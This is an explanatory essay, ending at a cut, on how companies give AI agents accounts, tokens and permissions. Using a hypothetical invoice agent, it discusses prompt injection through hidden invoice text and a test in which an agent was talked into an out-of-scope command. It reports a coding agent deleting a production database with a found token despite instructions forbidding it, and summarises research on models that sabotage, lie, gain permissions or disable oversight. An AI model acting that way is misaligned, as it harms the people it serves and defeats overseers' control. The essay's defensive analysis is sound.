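Suppose Mira may read 4,000 supplier accounts and the payroll clerk may read 300 salary files. An agent that helps both needs an account with access to all 4,300 records, and it can become a confused deputy even if no one acts maliciously.

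The company wants Mira's requests to reach only the records that both she and the agent's account may open. With a plain service account, the system checks only the account's permissions, so her requests can also reach records that she may not open herself. The number of these records grows with every new group of users, since each group adds permissions to the account that the others don't have.

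The company could tell the model not to show salaries to Mira, but this would protect them only if the model followed the instruction. Checking permissions in the software around the model would be more reliable, but that software would need its own copy of everyone's permissions, and a mistake in it would expose files that the file server could have protected. Giving accounts and payroll separate agents would work well, but the same approach would work badly for 50 departments.

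It is safer to tell the file server who is asking, which is how Kasselman and colleagues handle users' authority. When an agent acts for a person, that person has to delegate the authority, normally by logging in and approving the access. The resulting token names both the person and the agent. The system that receives it must use both names when deciding whether to allow the request, and the audit record must include them. The service model is therefore only half of the draft's design. It uses workload identity to establish which agent is calling, and the design adds a token carrying delegated authority to establish which person the agent is acting for.

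Checking each request still wouldn't stop every leak. If the agent summarized the salary files for the payroll clerk and kept the summary in its notes, it could repeat the figures to Mira without opening a file. The company would also have to keep the agent's notes for each user separate.

### Okta's objection and the likely reply

Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) argues against the service model on the grounds that a service account has a fixed identity and doesn't record which human gave the order. It adds that a service account is safe because its code limits what it does, while a well-written prompt can get an agent to do almost anything. When many agents share a stored credential, one leaked file exposes every system the credential opens.

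Kasselman and colleagues, including Parecki of Okta, would agree with much of this. They reject static keys and want short-lived credentials, and their tokens identify the user whenever there is one. The objection is mostly to old-style service accounts, which they don't defend.

Okta's demonstration looks a lot like that design. A security analyst logged in and asked an agent to investigate a server in Okta's lab. The agent exchanged tokens to get one that named both the analyst and itself, and Okta's software used that token to issue a certificate for that session only. The agent never held a readable credential. It reached the server 37 seconds after the analyst began.

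The demonstration also gives some support to the service model. The agent could only read data, and the server's operating system enforced a list of permitted commands. When Okta's tester asked the agent to analyze the memory of a running program, a plausible request but outside its job, the model agreed after a few attempts. The operating system blocked the command anyway. This is one vendor's test of its own product, but it shows why fixed limits can still be useful when the agent's code no longer limits its behavior. Okta's point about persuasion still applies to everything those limits allow, and the draft offers less of a response to it.

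Sources still disagree about whether an agent always acts for a particular person. Okta describes the principal as a human and an agent together, and in its demonstration the token could exist only if the analyst was present. Kasselman and colleagues also let an agent obtain access on its own behalf. If Mira's company wants the agent to check invoices at 3 a.m., when no one is there to log in, it needs something like Kasselman and colleagues' approach, with permissions narrow enough to be acceptable whoever started the job. When Mira asks the agent a question at her desk, the company can use her authority to limit the agent's access.

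## The case for treating an agent as a delegate with a user's token

In the delegate model, an agent presents an access token that a user has approved, and other systems check the agent's requests against that user's permissions. For example, if Mira can look up suppliers and draft payments, her company could let an invoice agent use some of her permissions for an afternoon. If she moves to another department and loses access to the ledger, the agent should lose it too.

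These tokens usually come from OAuth 2.0, which Kasselman and colleagues also use for agents acting in their own name. People originally used OAuth to share access without sharing passwords. IESG's *WG Review* (2026), a notice from the IETF's steering group, gives the example of someone who wants a printing website to print their private pictures from a photo-sharing site. With OAuth, the printing website can fetch the pictures without learning their password or gaining control of the account.

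### From consent screen to access token

Mira's agent runs inside an app that her company has registered with its authorization server. Before the agent can use the payment system on her behalf, she has to connect the two:

1. Mira clicks "connect" in the app, which sends her browser to the authorization server. The request contains the app's name, the scopes it wants and a scrambled copy of a secret that the app has just made up.
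2. The server checks Mira's login and shows her a consent screen, which lists what the app wants to do, such as reading invoices and drafting payments.
3. She clicks "allow". The server sends her browser back to the app with a short-lived code that works once.
4. The app sends the server the code and the original secret. The server scrambles the secret, compares it with the copy from step 1 and issues an access token. A thief who intercepted the code couldn't get a token without the secret.
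5. The app presents the token with each request. The payment system checks who issued it, whether it has expired and whether its scope covers the request.

Mira types her password only on the authorization server's page, so the app never has it. She can withdraw her consent later, although a payment system that checks tokens without contacting the authorization server may keep accepting the app's token until it expires.

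Consent screens work better for an app with a few buttons than for an agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, points out that a click shows clearly what someone wants, while an agent may have to interpret a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice with a spoken instruction. Suppose Mira agrees to "draft payments" on the screen and then tells the agent to "sort these out". The agent has to work out what she meant, and the token covers any payment it drafts.

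### One name in the token or two

A decoded access token is mostly a short list of claims. In the simplest kind, the payment system sees only Mira:

```json
{
  "sub": "mira@company.example",
  "aud": "payments.company.example",
  "scope": "invoices.read payments.draft"
}
```

Here `sub`, the subject, is the person whose authority the token carries, `aud` is the system that should accept it, and `scope` lists the permitted operations. A token can also name the agent, in a claim called `act`, for actor:

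```json
{
  "sub": "mira@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "payments.company.example",
  "scope": "invoices.read payments.draft"
}
```

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, allows both. With the first token, the agent impersonates Mira and is indistinguishable from her to the payment system. With the second, she delegates to the agent, which keeps its own identity and acts as her representative. The standard describes delegation with the words "In a sense, A is an agent for B," though it wasn't written about language models.

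Impersonation can be limited. Both tokens above have the same narrow scope, and an impersonation token can also expire quickly or work only once. But the payment system can't apply a rule about agents unless the request identifies the caller as an agent. If the company bans agents from approving payments, the payment system can enforce the ban itself only with the second token.

An agent gets a delegation token through token exchange. Suppose it holds a token from Mira for one system and needs one for the payment system. It sends the authorization server Mira's token as the `subject_token`, its own token as the `actor_token`, the name of the payment system and the scope it wants. The server validates both tokens and checks whether the agent may act for Mira, which her token can specify in a `may_act` claim. The server then issues a new token for the payment system. If the agent sends only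 Mira's token, it can get only an impersonation token.

The standard leaves some gaps. The server decides whether to name the agent in the new token, even when it has received both identities. The exchange also doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so canceling Mira's first token may not cancel the second. The standard's examples include tokens that last a minute and others that last an hour. At three seconds per draft, an agent Mira had tried to stop could draft another 20 payments on a one-minute token, or 1,200 on a one-hour token.

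### Asking Mira about a particular agent

RFC 8693 doesn't cover how the agent first gets Mira's consent or her token. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), an Internet-Draft, proposes adding the agent to the consent process by changing two of the steps above. In step 1, the app adds a `requested_actor` parameter that identifies the agent, so the consent screen can show Mira that the invoice agent wants to draft payments. In step 4, the app also sends an `actor_token` that proves the agent's identity. The server issues an access token only if this is the agent Mira approved, and the token must name both Mira and the agent.

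This would be an improvement for an app that runs several agents. If the app also has an agent that books travel, that agent couldn't use the consent Mira gave for invoices. But the draft makes the consent screen optional, which is odd in a proposal about explicit consent. Senarath and Dissanayaka last revised the draft in August 2025, and it expired in February 2026.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) covers how to describe the agent consistently as a request moves between systems. Many companies use the app's registration to infer which agent is calling, which doesn't work when one app runs several agents. McGuinness separates the identities of the registered app, the person who authorizes the work and the agent that does it. Because systems now use the `sub` field for people, service accounts and AI agents, an extra label can show what kind of entity each identity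 belongs to.

McGuinness's draft takes 111 pages to do this, partly because several kinds of token have to carry the same information. It still leaves each company to decide whether an agent may act for Mira and, if so, how to narrow her permissions. The April version was valid only until November 1, 2026.

There are many rival proposals. At a June 1 meeting of the IETF's OAuth working group, George Fletcher reported finding 32 drafts about agents and delegation from the previous six months, according to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). Even using Claude to find and assess them, he had more than he could process. Fletcher wants a more capable mechanism than a pair of names. Bjorn Hjelm complained that people were proposing solutions without agreeing on the problem. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, doubted that OAuth was the right foundation and pointed to a newer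 protocol, AAuth, which had three deployments.

Three days later, the IETF's steering group approved a new charter for the working group (IETF, *Web Authorization Protocol*, 2026). The charter includes authorization for agents acting on behalf of users in the group's work, but none of the three milestones proposed for 2026 was a standard for agent delegation. For now, a company that wants tokens naming both Mira and her agent can build on RFC 8693 but must add its own conventions.

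### Why identity specialists favor delegation

South's main argument is about accountability. If a token names both the user and the agent, the log can show who authorized an action and which agent carried it out.

Companies can already do much of this. When an employee asks an assistant to search the customer database and update a project tracker, existing OAuth methods work well because one organization controls the logins, the permissions and the systems. South limits the claim to this setting, with the user present, and excludes agents that click through websites in a browser. Those agents bypass the interfaces that check tokens, and a website can hardly tell their clicks from the user's.

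An earlier paper that South wrote with Samuele Marro and others, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), goes further by proposing one credential for the user, one for the agent and a third that links them and limits what the agent may do. A website could then check that an agent represents a real person and what that person has allowed, without relying on the agent's own claims.

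But perhaps the best argument for delegation is that a delegate starts with the permissions the company already maintains for Mira and can only lose some of them. An agent with its own account needs permissions broad enough for everyone it serves. The weakness of delegation is that the agent inherits any mistake in Mira's permissions, much as Kiro seems to have worked with an engineer's overly broad access at Amazon.

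### Three lists of permissions

Under the delegate model, the agent's effective permission should be the intersection of what the user may do, what the agent may do and what the task allows. An action has to be on all three lists:

effective permission = user ∩ agent ∩ task

McGuinness defines delegation as letting someone exercise "a subset of the principal's rights", so an agent acting for Mira can't have more permissions than Mira does. RFC 8693 doesn't require the rest of the rule, so a company has to apply it through its own policies.

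Suppose the company has 5,000 suppliers and Mira can also change their bank details. The company lets the invoice agent read any supplier's account and draft payments, but nothing more. Mira asks the agent to handle 40 invoices from 40 suppliers.

| Action | Mira | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier accounts | 4,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Draft payments | Yes | Yes | One per invoice | 40 drafts |
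| Approve payments | Up to $5,000 each | No | No | No |
| Change bank details | Yes | No | No | No |

If the agent impersonated Mira with no further limits, it would get everything in her column. It could read 4,000 accounts and approve payments. One payment at her limit to each of those suppliers would total $20 million. Under the rule, it can read 40 accounts and prepare 40 drafts, but it can't pay anyone.

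All three lists matter. The agent's list stops it from approving payments, although Mira can. Mira's list stops it from opening accounts she can't open, so if she has no access to one of the 40 suppliers, the agent gets only 39 accounts. The task's list cuts the accounts from 4,000 to 40, but it is the hardest to write because someone has to turn "check these invoices" into 40 account numbers. A program could copy the numbers from the invoices, but then anyone who emailed an invoice could add an account to the list.

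### Hardy's compiler and Mira's invoice

The name "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so it had permission to write to the system directory that held them and the billing records. One customer gave the billing file's name, and the compiler wrote over the company's bills. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

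Intersecting the customer's permissions with the compiler's would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because the customer couldn't write to the statistics file. The compiler needed the customer's authority to write the output file and its own to write the statistics, and it couldn't specify which it was using. Hardy's solution was capabilities, which combine a reference to a file with permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply permission to write to the output file along with its name.

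An agent can keep the two kinds of authority separate in a similar way, using a token from Mira for supplier accounts and its own token for saving its work log. The intersection rule should apply to what the agent does for Mira, not to saving the log.

An invoice with hidden instructions recreates Hardy's problem, but this time an outsider is using Mira's authority. Naming her in the token doesn't help, because she did start the task and does have the permissions, and nothing in the token shows that a stranger chose the action.

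The narrow permissions do help. If the hidden text tells the agent to change the supplier's bank details, the system refuses because neither the agent's permissions nor the task's include that action. This protects the payment only if drafts take the bank account from the supplier's record. If the agent can type any account number into a draft, the hidden text could tell it to enter the attacker's account without changing the record.

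Suppose the hidden text is instead an instruction to draft a payment of $4,800 for a $3,200 invoice. The system accepts the draft because Mira asked the agent to draft a payment for that invoice. The intersection rule can't catch the wrong amount, though Mira or a later check might.

### Chains of agents

The invoice agent might ask a second agent to check the tax on one invoice. Under RFC 8693, the second agent's token can record the whole chain by putting one `act` claim inside another:

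```json
{
  "sub": "mira@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "tax-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is making the request, and the inner one came before it. Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to base its decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the company learns that someone has compromised the invoice agent, a ledger that follows the standard can't refuse the tax agent's request on the grounds that the invoice agent appears in the token's history. The company has to make the authorization server refuse to issue the token.

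Permissions should also shrink along the chain. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, state that each step must narrow the permitted actions, so the tax agent should get one invoice and not all 40. They find that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but lacks a way to handle longer chains. Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, attribute this gap to the lack of common rules for preserving and checking the chain through several token exchanges. Their draft offers six sets of rules, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether the receiver can verify it.

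South describes two ways to narrow a token. The agent can ask the authorization server for a narrower one at every step, which keeps the company in control but takes time. Or, with formats such as macaroons and Biscuits, whoever holds a token can add restrictions to it without contacting anyone. This is faster and suits agents from different companies, but Mira's company may struggle to cancel tokens that agents have already passed on. South suggests limiting how many times a token can be used as well as how long it lasts. If the payment system keeps count, a token good for 40 drafts can't be used for a 41st, even if the cancellation arrives late.

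Standards for requests that cross company boundaries are further along. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, reports that the IETF's steering group has approved a specification for them. If the tax agent belongs to an outside firm, Mira's authorization server issues a short-lived grant for that firm, and the firm's server checks the grant and issues a token. The firm then knows who originally authorized the request and that Mira's company vouches for it. But according to McGuinness, this specification carries the person's identity, while his draft addresses the separate job of describing the agents.

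### Agents that serve several people

A token that names Mira keeps a shared agent from opening salary files for her, but it helps less when several people read the answer. In South's example, a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can look up salaries with the CFO's permissions and may then post them for everyone in the channel to see. South advises matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will receive its output, but finds no standard way to work out which permissions those people share.

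The cautious approach is to give the agent only the permissions that everyone in the channel shares, but this can leave very little. Mira can open supplier accounts and the payroll clerk can open salary files, but neither has access to the other's records, so an agent in a channel with both of them could open none of them. Chat channels also keep their history, so someone who joins on Friday can read an answer that was suitable for everyone present when the agent posted it on Monday. A company could avoid most of these problems by having the agent answer sensitive questions privately, using one person's token at a time, though that loses much of the benefit of sharing an agent.

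### Agents with no user present

Mira isn't there to click "allow" at 3 a.m., so the app can hold a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that it trades for new access tokens without her. But her consent gets out of date. An agent she connected in January could still be acting in her name in October, on invoices she has never heard of. By then it is close to a service account in Mira's name, and it will stop working if she leaves the company. An actual service account therefore suits a nightly job better.

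Some jobs outlast the login session of the person who started them. South's example is an agent that sets up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits over several weeks. South wants such an agent to have a lasting identity separate from that person's. Anyone who stole that identity could use it for weeks across several systems, so the company must be able to delete it from all of them at once.

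People can also approve an individual action while they are away from their desks. With Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, the agent asks the authorization server for approval, and the server sends a request to Mira's phone. The agent can continue with the other invoices while it waits for her answer. Otsuka and colleagues argue that CIBA can't keep up with autonomous agents. It seems better suited to a few large payments than to 40 small ones.

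When Mira does approve a payment, she needs to see what the payment system will do. DeCock describes an early draft designed for this. The payment system rejects the agent's request and returns a signed description of the exact operation. The app takes this to the authorization server, which prompts the right person to approve the operation and, if they agree, issues a token for it. The agent retries with that token. The agent can't show Mira one amount and send another, because any change to the description would break the signature. If the agent only asks her "OK to pay?" in a chat window, the payment system can't verify that she answered.

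### Why a token should work only for its holder

So far, the agent that Mira approved has held the token. But most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. The sample response in Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft includes a bearer token, so a thief might be able to use even a token that names the invoice agent.

Salesloft makes Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to those companies' other systems, including their Salesforce databases. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data out of Salesforce over about ten days, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Google's security researchers estimated that the campaign might have affected more than 700 organizations. The attackers didn't need to fool anyone at those organizations or get past a second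 login check, because the employees who connected Drift had already logged in. Salesloft and Salesforce eventually revoked the tokens.

Binding a token to its holder makes a copied token much less useful. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key in the token, and the agent must prove with each request that it holds the matching private key. It can do this with a signature, as in DPoP, or with a certificate on the connection. FAPI, the OpenID Foundation's security profile for banking and other high-risk services, already requires bound tokens. Jones and colleagues add that the authorization server should check who is asking to exchange a token, because otherwise a thief could trade one stolen token for others.

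Whether binding would have stopped the Drift attackers depends on where Salesloft would have kept the private keys. If the keys had been stored with the tokens, the attackers could have stolen both. Keys in separate hardware that never releases them would have been much harder to copy, but an attacker who controlled Drift's servers might still have used them from there. Binding also would not stop the attack that uses hidden text in the invoice, because the real agent sends that request with the real key.

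## The case for treating an agent as an insider

User accounts, service accounts and tokens determine what an agent may do, but they do much less about an agent that misuses its permissions, such as one that obeys hidden text in an invoice and drafts a payment to a fraudster. Organizations have long had this problem with people. If Mira invented a supplier and approved a payment to it, her password would be correct and the amount could be well under her limit. Security staff call anyone with authorized access like hers an insider, and some of them now want organizations to plan for AI agents in the same way.

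### Authorized access and possible harm

The official US definitions of "insider threat" apply to honest people too, although the term sounds like an accusation. The National Insider Threat Task Force, which develops policy for federal agencies, defines it as the threat that an insider will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm US security (National Counterintelligence and Security Center, *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, 2011). *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the term for other organizations and includes harm from "malicious, complacent, or unintentional acts".

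Both definitions require authorized access and the potential to cause harm, but not malice. Mira became an insider when the company gave her a login, and she remains one even if she never does anything wrong.

CISA's types of insider threat fit the mishaps with Mira's invoices quite well. A clerk who paid the same invoice twice would be an accidental threat. So would one who opened an infected attachment, which is CISA's own example. Something similar happens to an agent that reads hidden instructions. A clerk who borrowed a colleague's password to finish a job would probably be negligent, CISA's word for people who know the rules and ignore them. Only the intentional type depends on a motive, which CISA describes as personal benefit or a grievance.

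An AI agent can therefore meet every part of these definitions except the requirement to be a person, because both agencies define an insider as "any person" with the relevant access.

### The parts of an insider-risk program

An insider-risk program is an organization's combined measures for preventing, detecting and answering harm by insiders. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), in *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, recommend 22 practices for such programs. They work at Carnegie Mellon University and drew on more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. Most programs, in government and business, include some form of these measures:

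- Vetting means checking people before they get access and again while they have it. Federal programs can use background investigations, foreign travel reports, financial disclosures and, for some jobs, polygraph results.
- Need-to-know limits apply even to people who pass vetting. Mira can open supplier accounts but not salary files, however trustworthy she is.
- Separation of duties splits a sensitive operation between people. If one clerk adds new suppliers and another approves their first payments, a fake supplier requires two dishonest clerks.
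- Activity monitoring records what people do on the organization's systems, compares it with what is normal for them and flags departures.
- Early intervention means acting on worrying behavior before it causes harm. A manager might talk to the employee or reduce their workload, since Gardner and colleagues also want organizations to arrange work so that it causes less stress and fewer mistakes.
- Removal of access closes the accounts of people who leave or who have become too great a risk.

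Several of these are ordinary access control. A program mainly adds staff who put the information together. Suppose a clerk resigns, downloads all the supplier accounts she can read and comes into the office on a Sunday. Human resources knows about the resignation, the IT department about the download and building security about the visit. Each has an innocent explanation, but someone who saw all three would probably ask her about them. For this reason, the federal policy requires agencies to bring such records together.

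### Nadella's argument from error and compromise

In June 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, wanted agents to have identities and sandboxes. By October, he had a more general argument, which he made in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He starts by observing that engineers could trace older software's behavior to a particular piece of code. They can't do this with an AI model, yet companies give models sensitive data and let them take important actions.

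Nadella would treat these models as insider risks because any capable actor that an organization lets into its important systems may make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, even if it isn't malicious. A company should therefore "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". It can buy a model from someone else, but it has to decide for itself what the model may access and do, and enforce those decisions with controls outside the model.

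Nadella traces this last point to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. This principle underlies Anderson's reference monitor, which was already a defense against insiders.

The essay sets out seven principles, which could apply to Mira's agent as follows:

| Principle | What Nadella wants | At Mira's company |
|---|---|---|
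| Model diversity | No important outcome depends on one model, and no model checks its own work | A different model compares the drafts with the invoices |
| Observe everything | Every meaningful action leaves tamper-proof evidence that people can read | The payment system writes the log, and the agent can't edit it |
| Verifiability | The organization keeps testing the whole system, including failures and attacks | Staff regularly send the agent fake invoices with hidden instructions |
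| Independent controls | The organization determines what a model can access and do | The company sets the payment limits, whatever model it uses |
| Independent auditability | No model controls both the system's behavior and the evidence about it | Auditors use bank records, not the agent's summary of its work |
| Containment | The organization assumes the model is compromised, and an authorized person can always stop it | A manager can halt the agent after 12 of 40 drafts |
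| Incident disclosure | The people affected hear about failures promptly, and the industry learns which controls failed | The company tells a supplier whose payment went to the wrong account |

Nadella also insists that people be able to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. But he concedes that this text isn't dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make it consistently match what the model is doing. He encourages companies to use models to check one another, but warns that they could end up with "nested black boxes", one opaque model watching another. At Mira's company, a second model might catch a wrong amount that the first one missed. A fixed rule in the payment system that blocks payments to unknown bank accounts would still be worth having, because it works even if both models are wrong.

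Containment is harder to apply than it sounds, because Nadella doesn't specify how much access a model should get when we "assume a model is compromised". The phrase has to mean something weaker than certainty, since a company that was certain its agent was compromised wouldn't give it any access to the ledger. One way to decide on access is to work out the largest loss the agent could cause. If Mira's agent can approve 40 payments at her limit, the largest loss is $200,000. If it can only draft payments, the company loses nothing until a person approves a bad one.

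### The memo's argument from misalignment

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. Their memo, published in June by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for misaligned behavior, and the AI Policy Network, is about models in high-stakes settings, above all US government agencies and their contractors. The argument runs roughly like this:

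1. Insider risk has two elements, authorized access and actions that could damage national security, whether or not anyone intends the damage.
2. Government agencies are giving AI models authorized access to sensitive information, networks and staff.
3. Models can take damaging actions that their organizations didn't intend, and may try to hide them.
4. The insider risk from models is therefore "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people.
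5. Existing programs were written for people, so they don't adequately cover models.
6. The government should adapt its established measures to models.

The second premise has the most direct support. Models now run on the US Department of War's classified networks. The department's GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users, and staff build agents there that may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

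Pistillo and colleagues support the third premise mostly with laboratory tests, and they describe what models did in those tests using terms from security manuals. Secretly reporting an employer to outsiders could be an unauthorized disclosure if the report contained classified information, and tampering with a system could be sabotage. They also list behavior that would make other harm worse, such as secretly gaining extra permissions or disabling oversight.

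The fifth premise, which Pistillo and colleagues call a coverage gap, mostly holds up. They acknowledge that some official definitions aren't limited to persons, but most are. DCSA (2026), the agency that oversees security at US defense contractors, still frames its reporting rules around cleared employees. CISA added material on AI when it revised its guide to insider-threat programs in September, three months after the memo. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material covers AI that someone uses to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that the guide leaves out the risk from an organization's own AI systems, and quotes security executives who would include it. One of them, Rex Booth of the identity company SailPoint, counts AI agents as insiders alongside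 contractors and vendors.

Where insider-risk programs have a gap, however, other security controls still apply. An agent's account still has permissions, and its actions still appear in logs. There may be no one whose job is to put the records together and act on them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the gap in insider-risk programs may make models riskier than people, but that would follow only if an organization's other controls didn't make up for it.

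They recommend three measures. Agencies should test models adversarially, in conditions that match the intended use, to find out whether a model can misuse its access and whether it tends to. Agencies should also monitor deployed models continuously and block misaligned actions promptly. Finally, they should keep strengthening controls that prevent harm even from a model that gets past the testing and monitoring. The third measure matters most if the first two fail, and it is sensible to plan for that when a model may be hiding what it does.

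Pistillo and colleagues also want a program to define which behavior disqualifies a model from access, and to have procedures for containing the model, revoking its authority and reviewing the case. These rules would correspond to the guidelines officials use to decide whether a person may see classified information.

### How far "functionally indistinguishable" holds

The claim in the fourth step is stronger in the memo's conclusion than in its abstract. In the abstract, Pistillo and colleagues write that the potential insider risk from models is functionally indistinguishable from the human kind. In the conclusion, they write that AI models themselves "have become functionally indistinguishable from human personnel". The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim, mainly because, as they caution, misaligned behavior in controlled adversarial tests doesn't necessarily mean that models will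 behave this way once deployed. They add that occasional anomalies have happened outside the laboratory, but they don't estimate how often.

Gardner and colleagues define insider risk as the impact and likelihood of an insider threat. For an agent, impact is much easier to assess than likelihood. If a clerk and an agent can both open the salary files, either would do the same damage by posting them online. But a test that pushes a model toward sabotage can show only that it is capable of sabotage, not whether an invoice agent would commit it once in a thousand tasks or never. Likelihood is hard to estimate for people too, since 3,000 court cases don't show how many employees never did anything wrong.

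The comparison also fails for whistleblowing. The executive order behind the federal programs bars them from trying to deter or detect legally protected whistleblowing by employees and contractors. A person who reports wrongdoing through the proper channel may therefore be outside the program's reach, but the order doesn't extend this protection to a model that sends the same report.

But the memo's argument works without the phrase. The official definition includes unwitting harm, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that models make mistakes. An agent that might send a classified file to the wrong address is therefore an insider risk, even if none of the behavior seen in the laboratory ever occurs in real use.

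Misalignment adds the risk that an agent will conceal what it does. When Mira's agent pays an invoice twice by mistake, both payments are in the log. An agent that was trying to hide a payment might describe it falsely or alter the log. A company can learn a lot from the agent's own reports if it expects only mistakes, but it needs records that the agent can't change if it also expects concealment.

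### Where the two arguments differ

Nadella begins his proposals by "setting aside the hard problem of alignment". He can do so because his argument would apply even to a perfectly aligned model, which could still misread an invoice or be tricked by hidden instructions. Pistillo and colleagues treat a model as an insider mainly because it might be misaligned, and secondarily because it might make mistakes.

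The difference affects how much weight a company should give to evidence about a particular model. Under the memo's approach, a model that passes every misalignment test for a year earns some trust, much as an employee with a clean record does, but the company keeps testing and monitoring it. Nadella would give those results less weight, because he thinks the most trustworthy system is the one that "enables us to trust the model the least".

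Suppose the company catches the model sabotaging a test. Pistillo and colleagues would have a rule for barring it, while Nadella offers no such rule and assumes that the model was already contained. Barring the model is the better answer, because even a contained agent has some permissions, and a company has little reason to give them to a model known to sabotage its work.

In most other respects, the measures against hidden instructions and against a misaligned model overlap. Tamper-proof records and controls outside the model are useful against both. Nadella can therefore leave alignment aside without losing much protection.

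### Motives and commercial interests

One objection to the insider model is that it credits software with motives. People betray employers out of greed or resentment, and a language model has no debts and can't resent a missed promotion. The official definitions partly answer this objection because they also cover people who do harm unintentionally. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) adds that programs are designed to detect "anomalous behavior, not to monitor people". An unusual download can be a warning sign even if nobody knows why it happened.

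That reply is only partly convincing. The task force's line comes from advice on reassuring employees, and the same programs may collect those employees' financial disclosures and disciplinary files. Much of an insider-risk program is about motives. Gardner and colleagues devote one practice to problems in the work environment and another to positive incentives, and neither has an obvious equivalent for an invoice agent. The memo's terms, such as "blackmailing" and "intentional lying", also make it easy to imagine a resentful employee. The objection is a good reason to choose carefully which measures to copy, but it doesn't show that an agent with access to the ledger is safe.

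A second objection is that the framing suits companies that sell tools for governing agents, such as Microsoft. In a product plan first published ten months before Nadella's essay, Microsoft (2025) described agents as operating "like human insiders" and announced that it was extending its insider-risk software to them. itelio's *Microsoft Purview for agents*, a copy of a Microsoft notice to customers, ties the feature to two subscriptions, Microsoft 365 E7 and Agent 365. Apollo Research also has an interest, because the memo recommends the kind of testing Apollo does.

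These interests are a reason to check the arguments, not to dismiss them. The case for containment rests on the facts that agents have access and make mistakes, which are true no matter who is selling what. Some of Nadella's advice could even cost Microsoft business, since a customer who took independent auditing seriously might prefer not to get its agents, their accounts and the software that monitors them from the same company. Nadella himself argues only that no single model should control both the behavior and the evidence, which leaves open whether a single vendor may.

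Customers should also check what such a tool covers. As Microsoft described it, its companion dashboard for agents listed other companies' agents but assigned risk levels only to those built with Microsoft's own products. A company relying on it could have known that an outside agent existed but would have had no rating of its behavior.

### Why an insider still needs an account

The insider model gives the company reasons to limit and monitor Mira's agent, but it doesn't include a way to issue credentials, so the agent still needs an account or a token under the user or service model.

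Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* shows how this works in practice. An administrator creates a monitoring policy, chooses a template for risky use of AI and adds the agent to the list of users the policy covers. The software monitors events such as the agent copying data out of the company, and scores its activity. The administrator can add the agent only if it already has its own identity. Agents aren't covered by default, so a company can have the same coverage gap as the government if nobody adds them to the list.

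The account an agent uses determines how much monitoring can reveal. An alert about a shared service account doesn't identify which agent caused it, and closing the account stops every agent that uses it. If an agent uses Mira's login to read 4,000 supplier accounts at 3 a.m., the alert names Mira, and the insider-risk staff may investigate her finances when they should be examining an invoice.

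## The case for a separate class of account for agents

Mira's company could avoid that mix-up by giving the agent a third kind of account, listed in the directory separately from employees and ordinary programs. A single rule, such as "No agent may approve a payment", could then cover every agent, including any the company adds later. If agents use employee or service accounts instead, an administrator first has to work out which users and services are really agents, and will probably miss some.

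Microsoft and Google both offer accounts made for agents. Their designs differ in ways that matter if someone steals a credential, but both reuse so much older technology that it's unclear what is new about them.

### Neither a user nor a service

Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) argues for a separate class of account by citing an accident at PocketOS, which sells software to car rental companies. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor ran into a credential mismatch during a routine job there. Although its instructions prohibited destructive actions without approval, it found a token with enough permissions and used it to delete the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

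Auth0, an identity company that belongs to Okta, thinks PocketOS had no good account to give the agent. A user account assumes someone who follows instructions, and a service account assumes fixed code that an auditor can read. Auth0 therefore wants agents to have an identity with four properties:

- The agent has its own entry in the directory, which records its version and ideally the person who answers for it.
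- It has its own permissions in business terms, such as issuing refunds under $50.
- When it acts for someone, the record names both of them.
- It has its own audit trail.

PocketOS is a poor example for this argument because the agent did its damage with a token it had found, which would have worked even if the agent had its own account. The same is true of the colleague's password in Mira's shared folder. Companies can already get most of the four properties by creating one service account per agent and using tokens that name the user. Auth0 itself wants to extend existing systems, not build a new kind of identity from scratch.

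A better argument is that people skip optional steps. An administrator can give every agent its own service account and record who is responsible for it, but nothing stops a busy administrator from reusing an old account. A directory with a separate account type for agents can require the name of a responsible person before it creates the account.

### What NIST heard in 2026

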